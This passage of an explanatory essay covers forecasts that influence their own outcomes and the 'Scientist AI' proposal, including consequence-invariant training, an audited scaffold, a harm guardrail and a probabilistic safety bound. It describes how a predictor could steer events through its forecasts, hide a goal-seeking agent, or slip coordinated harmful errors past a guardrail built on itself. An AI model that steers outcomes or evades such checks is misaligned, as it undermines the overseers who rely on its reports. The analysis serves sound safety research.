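Developers can also release forecasts, let them influence events and train on the results without giving the forecaster a stake. They have to treat the outcome as fixed each time they adjust the forecast. The reason this works follows from the formula for a strictly proper score, V(p) + V′(p)(q − p), where V(p) is the expected score of an accurate report. If the probability q moves with the report, so that q = f(p), the slope of the expected score is:

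V″(p)(f(p) − p) + V′(p)f′(p)

The second term is the speaker's stake multiplied by his influence, and it is the reason his best report is usually inaccurate. If the calculation instead holds q fixed at the value that the last report produced, the second term disappears:

V″(p)(f(p) − p)

This slope is positive if the forecast is too low and negative if it is too high. It is zero only if p = f(p), so a forecaster who follows it can stop only at a fixed point.

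Ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes works this way. Under the Brier score, each update moves the forecast slightly towards 1 if the event happened and towards 0 if it didn't, so on average the forecast moves towards the real probability. A developer who tries many forecasts and reinforces those that scored well restores the missing term. For the speaker whose influence α is 0.4 and whose fixed point is 0.7, gradient descent leads to a forecast of 0.7, while reinforcing high-scoring forecasts leads to a claim of certainty. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a developer can restore the term by accident, for instance by choosing among learning algorithms according to their total scores.

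Adding a bonus to the score shows the difference between the two methods. If the newspaper's system in the bank run example received a bonus of 1 whenever there was no run, a version that maximised its score would reassure readers. A version that learns with the outcome held fixed would make the same forecasts as before, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast once the outcome is fixed.

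The same reasoning explains why the starting figure in that example determines which fixed point the forecasts reach. Each update depends only on whether the latest forecast was too high or too low, so no step compares a forecast of 10% with one of 90%. A person who knew this could still decide the bank's fate by choosing the starting figure.

Forecasts don't always settle. Suppose each revision closes a share s of the gap between the forecast and the probability it produced. Near a fixed point, each revision multiplies the remaining error by:

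1 − s(1 − f′)

Complete retraining closes the whole gap, so s is 1 and the multiplier is f′. When f(p) = 1 − p, the multiplier is −1, which is why the forecasts in the earlier example never settled. If each revision closes only a fifth of the gap, the forecasts go from 0.9 to 0.74, then to 0.644, and converge on 0.5.

Smaller steps don't help if f′ is above 1. At the bank's 60% fixed point it is about 1.2, so small errors grow and the forecasts move towards 10% or 90%. In the Covid-19 example, which has no fixed point, small revisions would leave the forecast hovering around the 50% threshold, with outbreaks in about half of the rounds. With more than two outcomes, convergence also depends on the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that small steps starting near a fixed point converge to it if people's reaction is weaker than the ratio of the rule's lowest curvature to its highest.

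### Regret and small traders

Oesterheld and colleagues get a similar result from no-regret learning, in which an algorithm tries to do as well over time as a rival. Their rival is given the probability that each of the algorithm's announcements produces, but not the outcome, and nobody hears its forecasts. Regret is the rival's total score minus the algorithm's. Under the Brier score, the expected regret in each round is the divergence, (p − f(p))², so an inaccurate forecast adds to regret even if it improves the algorithm's score.

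Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret falls to zero if and only if average error does, provided that scores stay bounded and people's reactions are continuous. The forecasts needn't converge, since they may keep moving between several fixed points.

The result depends on how the rival is scored. If each of the rival's forecasts were scored on the events that forecast would have caused, the algorithm would have to match the best-scoring forecast, which is usually inaccurate.

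Prediction markets can also reduce each trader's stake by dividing the influence among many people. Suppose N traders with equal weight each submit a forecast, the public sees the average, and each trader's pay depends on the Brier score of his own forecast. A trader who exaggerates takes the full penalty for his error but moves the public forecast by only 1/N of the exaggeration. The table shows the result when α is 0.4, the fixed point is 0.7 and all the traders know how the public will react.

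| Traders | Public forecast | Real probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.820 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.706 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.001 |

One large trader is enough to make the market's forecast wrong. If he has half the total weight and thousands of tiny traders share the rest, he reports 0.77, they report 0.72, and the public forecast is 0.75. The real probability is 0.72, as the small traders reported. Anyone who noticed this would do better to follow the small traders, but if everyone did, the small traders' forecasts would start to influence the event.

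Small traders have no individual reason to push the market towards a particular fixed point, but they can't avoid ending up at one. In the bank run example, if they all expect the market to settle at 90%, they will all report 90% and be right.

### A predictor trained on a fixed record

These learning procedures and markets still score forecasts on events that the forecasts have influenced. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that the effects of releasing a prediction never feed back into the training of the predictor that made it. The paper gives requirements and a safety argument for a planned system called Scientist AI. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Yoshua Bengio about the project, compares the predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is.

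Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers are "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Their standard is the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is whatever the questioner asks the predictor to assume, and Dₙ is a fixed record of n observations. The prior P₀ assigns probability to many possible explanations of the world, with more for simpler ones. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to explanations that account well for the record. An honest predictor comes as close to the resulting probability as its computing power allows.

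This is a form of sincerity with an added condition on where the beliefs come from. It excludes strategic delusion, because the formula does not include what a system would gain by believing that a product is safe. It allows honest mistakes, since the record may be misleading. Unlike the predictive definition, it does not depend on the listener. If the posterior probability of a flood is 0.4, the honest answer is 0.4, even if the listener will halve it.

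Most text records what people have said, which may be false, so a system that learned to continue it would learn to say what people say. Bengio and colleagues therefore require developers to rewrite the data before training. If the Flat Earth Society says on a web page that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the rewritten data records that the society said so. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. The system must also consider the truth of each recorded claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. This is meant to let people ask the system what is true instead of what someone would say.

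The training rule, consequence-invariant training, forbids developers to reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its released answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences. Training may penalise it for misjudging how likely a bank run is after an announcement of 90%, but not for causing the run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, in which training must treat two futures alike if they are equally likely given the past. They illustrate it with a random walk, in which a counter moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the counter through its choice of forecasts. To bring the counter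 to +5, for example, it would announce 75% whenever the counter was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

If the line is reflected about zero, the reflected future is equally likely, so a predictor with the required symmetry must behave as a mirror image on the two sides. If it announces 75% at +3, it must announce 25% at −3, which pushes the counter away from +5. It therefore can't steer the counter to +5 from everywhere on the line.

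It could still steer the counter to zero, because reflection leaves zero unchanged. The protection the rule gives therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They require this symmetry only of the training process, because a real predictor will make asymmetric errors that break it.

### Who chooses among accurate answers

The scaffold, not the predictor, decides what to release. It is a layer of code that people can inspect, and it can query the predictor for what would follow from each possible announcement, including none. If the predictor modeled Armstrong and O'Rourke's company perfectly, it would predict a profit of 6 if nothing were announced and 7.8 if a forecast of 6 were announced. The scaffold could also search for the forecast that would be accurate once announced, which is 10.5.

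Each of these questions has only one correct answer, so the predictor has no choice to exploit. A choice arises only when the scaffold decides what to announce. If several announcements would be accurate, Bengio and colleagues require it to choose by explicit criteria that people have audited, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank run example, it could announce 10% for that reason. This choice would still determine the bank's future, but the reason for it would be written down, so others could object to it.

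If no announcement would be accurate, the scaffold may release the one that comes closest. If it followed only this rule in the Covid-19 example, it would announce 50% and allow the outbreak, the same bad result as with the Brier score. A scaffold that also accounted for predicted harm could announce 51% or, better, publish a separate forecast for each policy.

The scaffold also has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability h of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln(h/(1 − h)), by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer could raise a 1% chance of harm to about 1.6% at most. The guardrail wouldn't stop the 50% forecast in the Covid-19 example, because an outbreak would also follow if the scaffold released nothing.

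All this depends on the predictor knowing how people react to announcements. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how much a system could learn from these results about a run on a real bank.

### What the safety bound proves

Training that never rewards influence might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability of this. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with releasing nothing. They have in mind harms that require many coordinated errors, such as an AI system escaping human oversight.

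They sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every stage of training:

Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is that after training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C × R, and the overall probability is an average across the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But nobody can currently calculate R or C, so the result is only as strong as the reasons for thinking both are small.

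The argument that R is small relies on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

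Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors could easily have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treated a certain style of conversation as harmless might make all 10,000 errors because of that one mistake. If one predictor in 100 made the mistake, R would be at least 0.01 in some band. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can collapse if many predictors with the same loss make the same kind of harmful errors.

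They expect C to be small because the training signal contains no information about which predictors are dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared a trait that also lowered the loss. Researchers could show that R is large by searching a band and finding many dangerous predictors, but an unsuccessful search wouldn't prove that R is small.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior instead of the real world, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. The system's safety depends on a separate assumption, stated by Bengio and colleagues, that even a perfect predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. That assumption could fail if many small risks added up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, even though every answer had passed a threshold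 of 0.5. The theorem also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between several predictors.

### Hidden goals and later training runs

One objection is that good prediction may require a system with goals. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist (a system that chooses outputs for their effects), because such systems are more general than collections of simple rules. A reader replies that developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, rather than starting with such an agent and asking it for predictions.

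Bengio and colleagues don't rule out a hidden goal-seeker, but argue that it could cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, which should be rare among predictors with the same loss. However, a single goal could produce thousands of coordinated errors. Their argument is therefore convincing only if training seldom produces compact goal-seeking systems, an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

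Another objection is that the predictor could have an incentive to shape the data used in later training runs. Once people act on its predictions, those predictions affect what data exists, and Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add such data to the record for the next run as ordinary observations. They reply that this gives the current predictor no incentive, because its own training uses a fixed record and can't reward it for shaping a future one.

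This answers the worry about incentives, but predictions can still distort what later systems learn. In the earlier hospital example, a simple model retrained after doctors stopped treating one group would report the higher death rate as those patients' risk. Scientist AI could instead attribute the extra deaths to the decision to stop treatment, because its record can include both that decision and the original prediction. But if every hospital had stopped treating such patients, only old records would show what treatment could achieve.

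Selection can also return between runs. The training rule forbids developers from choosing predictors by how well their released predictions turned out, but customers can still abandon a forecasting service after a bad year. As Hudson pointed out, this can favour systems that influence events, even if nobody intends it.

Removing the predictor's stake also doesn't guarantee that it reports what it knows, because the impossibility theorem on feedback by Friedl and colleagues applies even to systems without goals. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring the predictor to state intermediate claims in ordinary language as it reasons and to give each a probability. Its final answer depends on those probabilities. People can inspect the claims, and training penalises inconsistencies among them. Bengio and colleagues concede that the system might still hold beliefs it can't express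 in words.

A final difficulty is that the guardrail relies on the same predictor whose answers it checks. If the predictor underestimates a danger, the guardrail will underestimate it too. *AI Safety* (September 2026), which supports the Scientist AI approach, recommends adding different and partly independent controls. For instance, if the predictor rated a software patch as safe to install, a separate test might reveal a fault that the predictor had missed.
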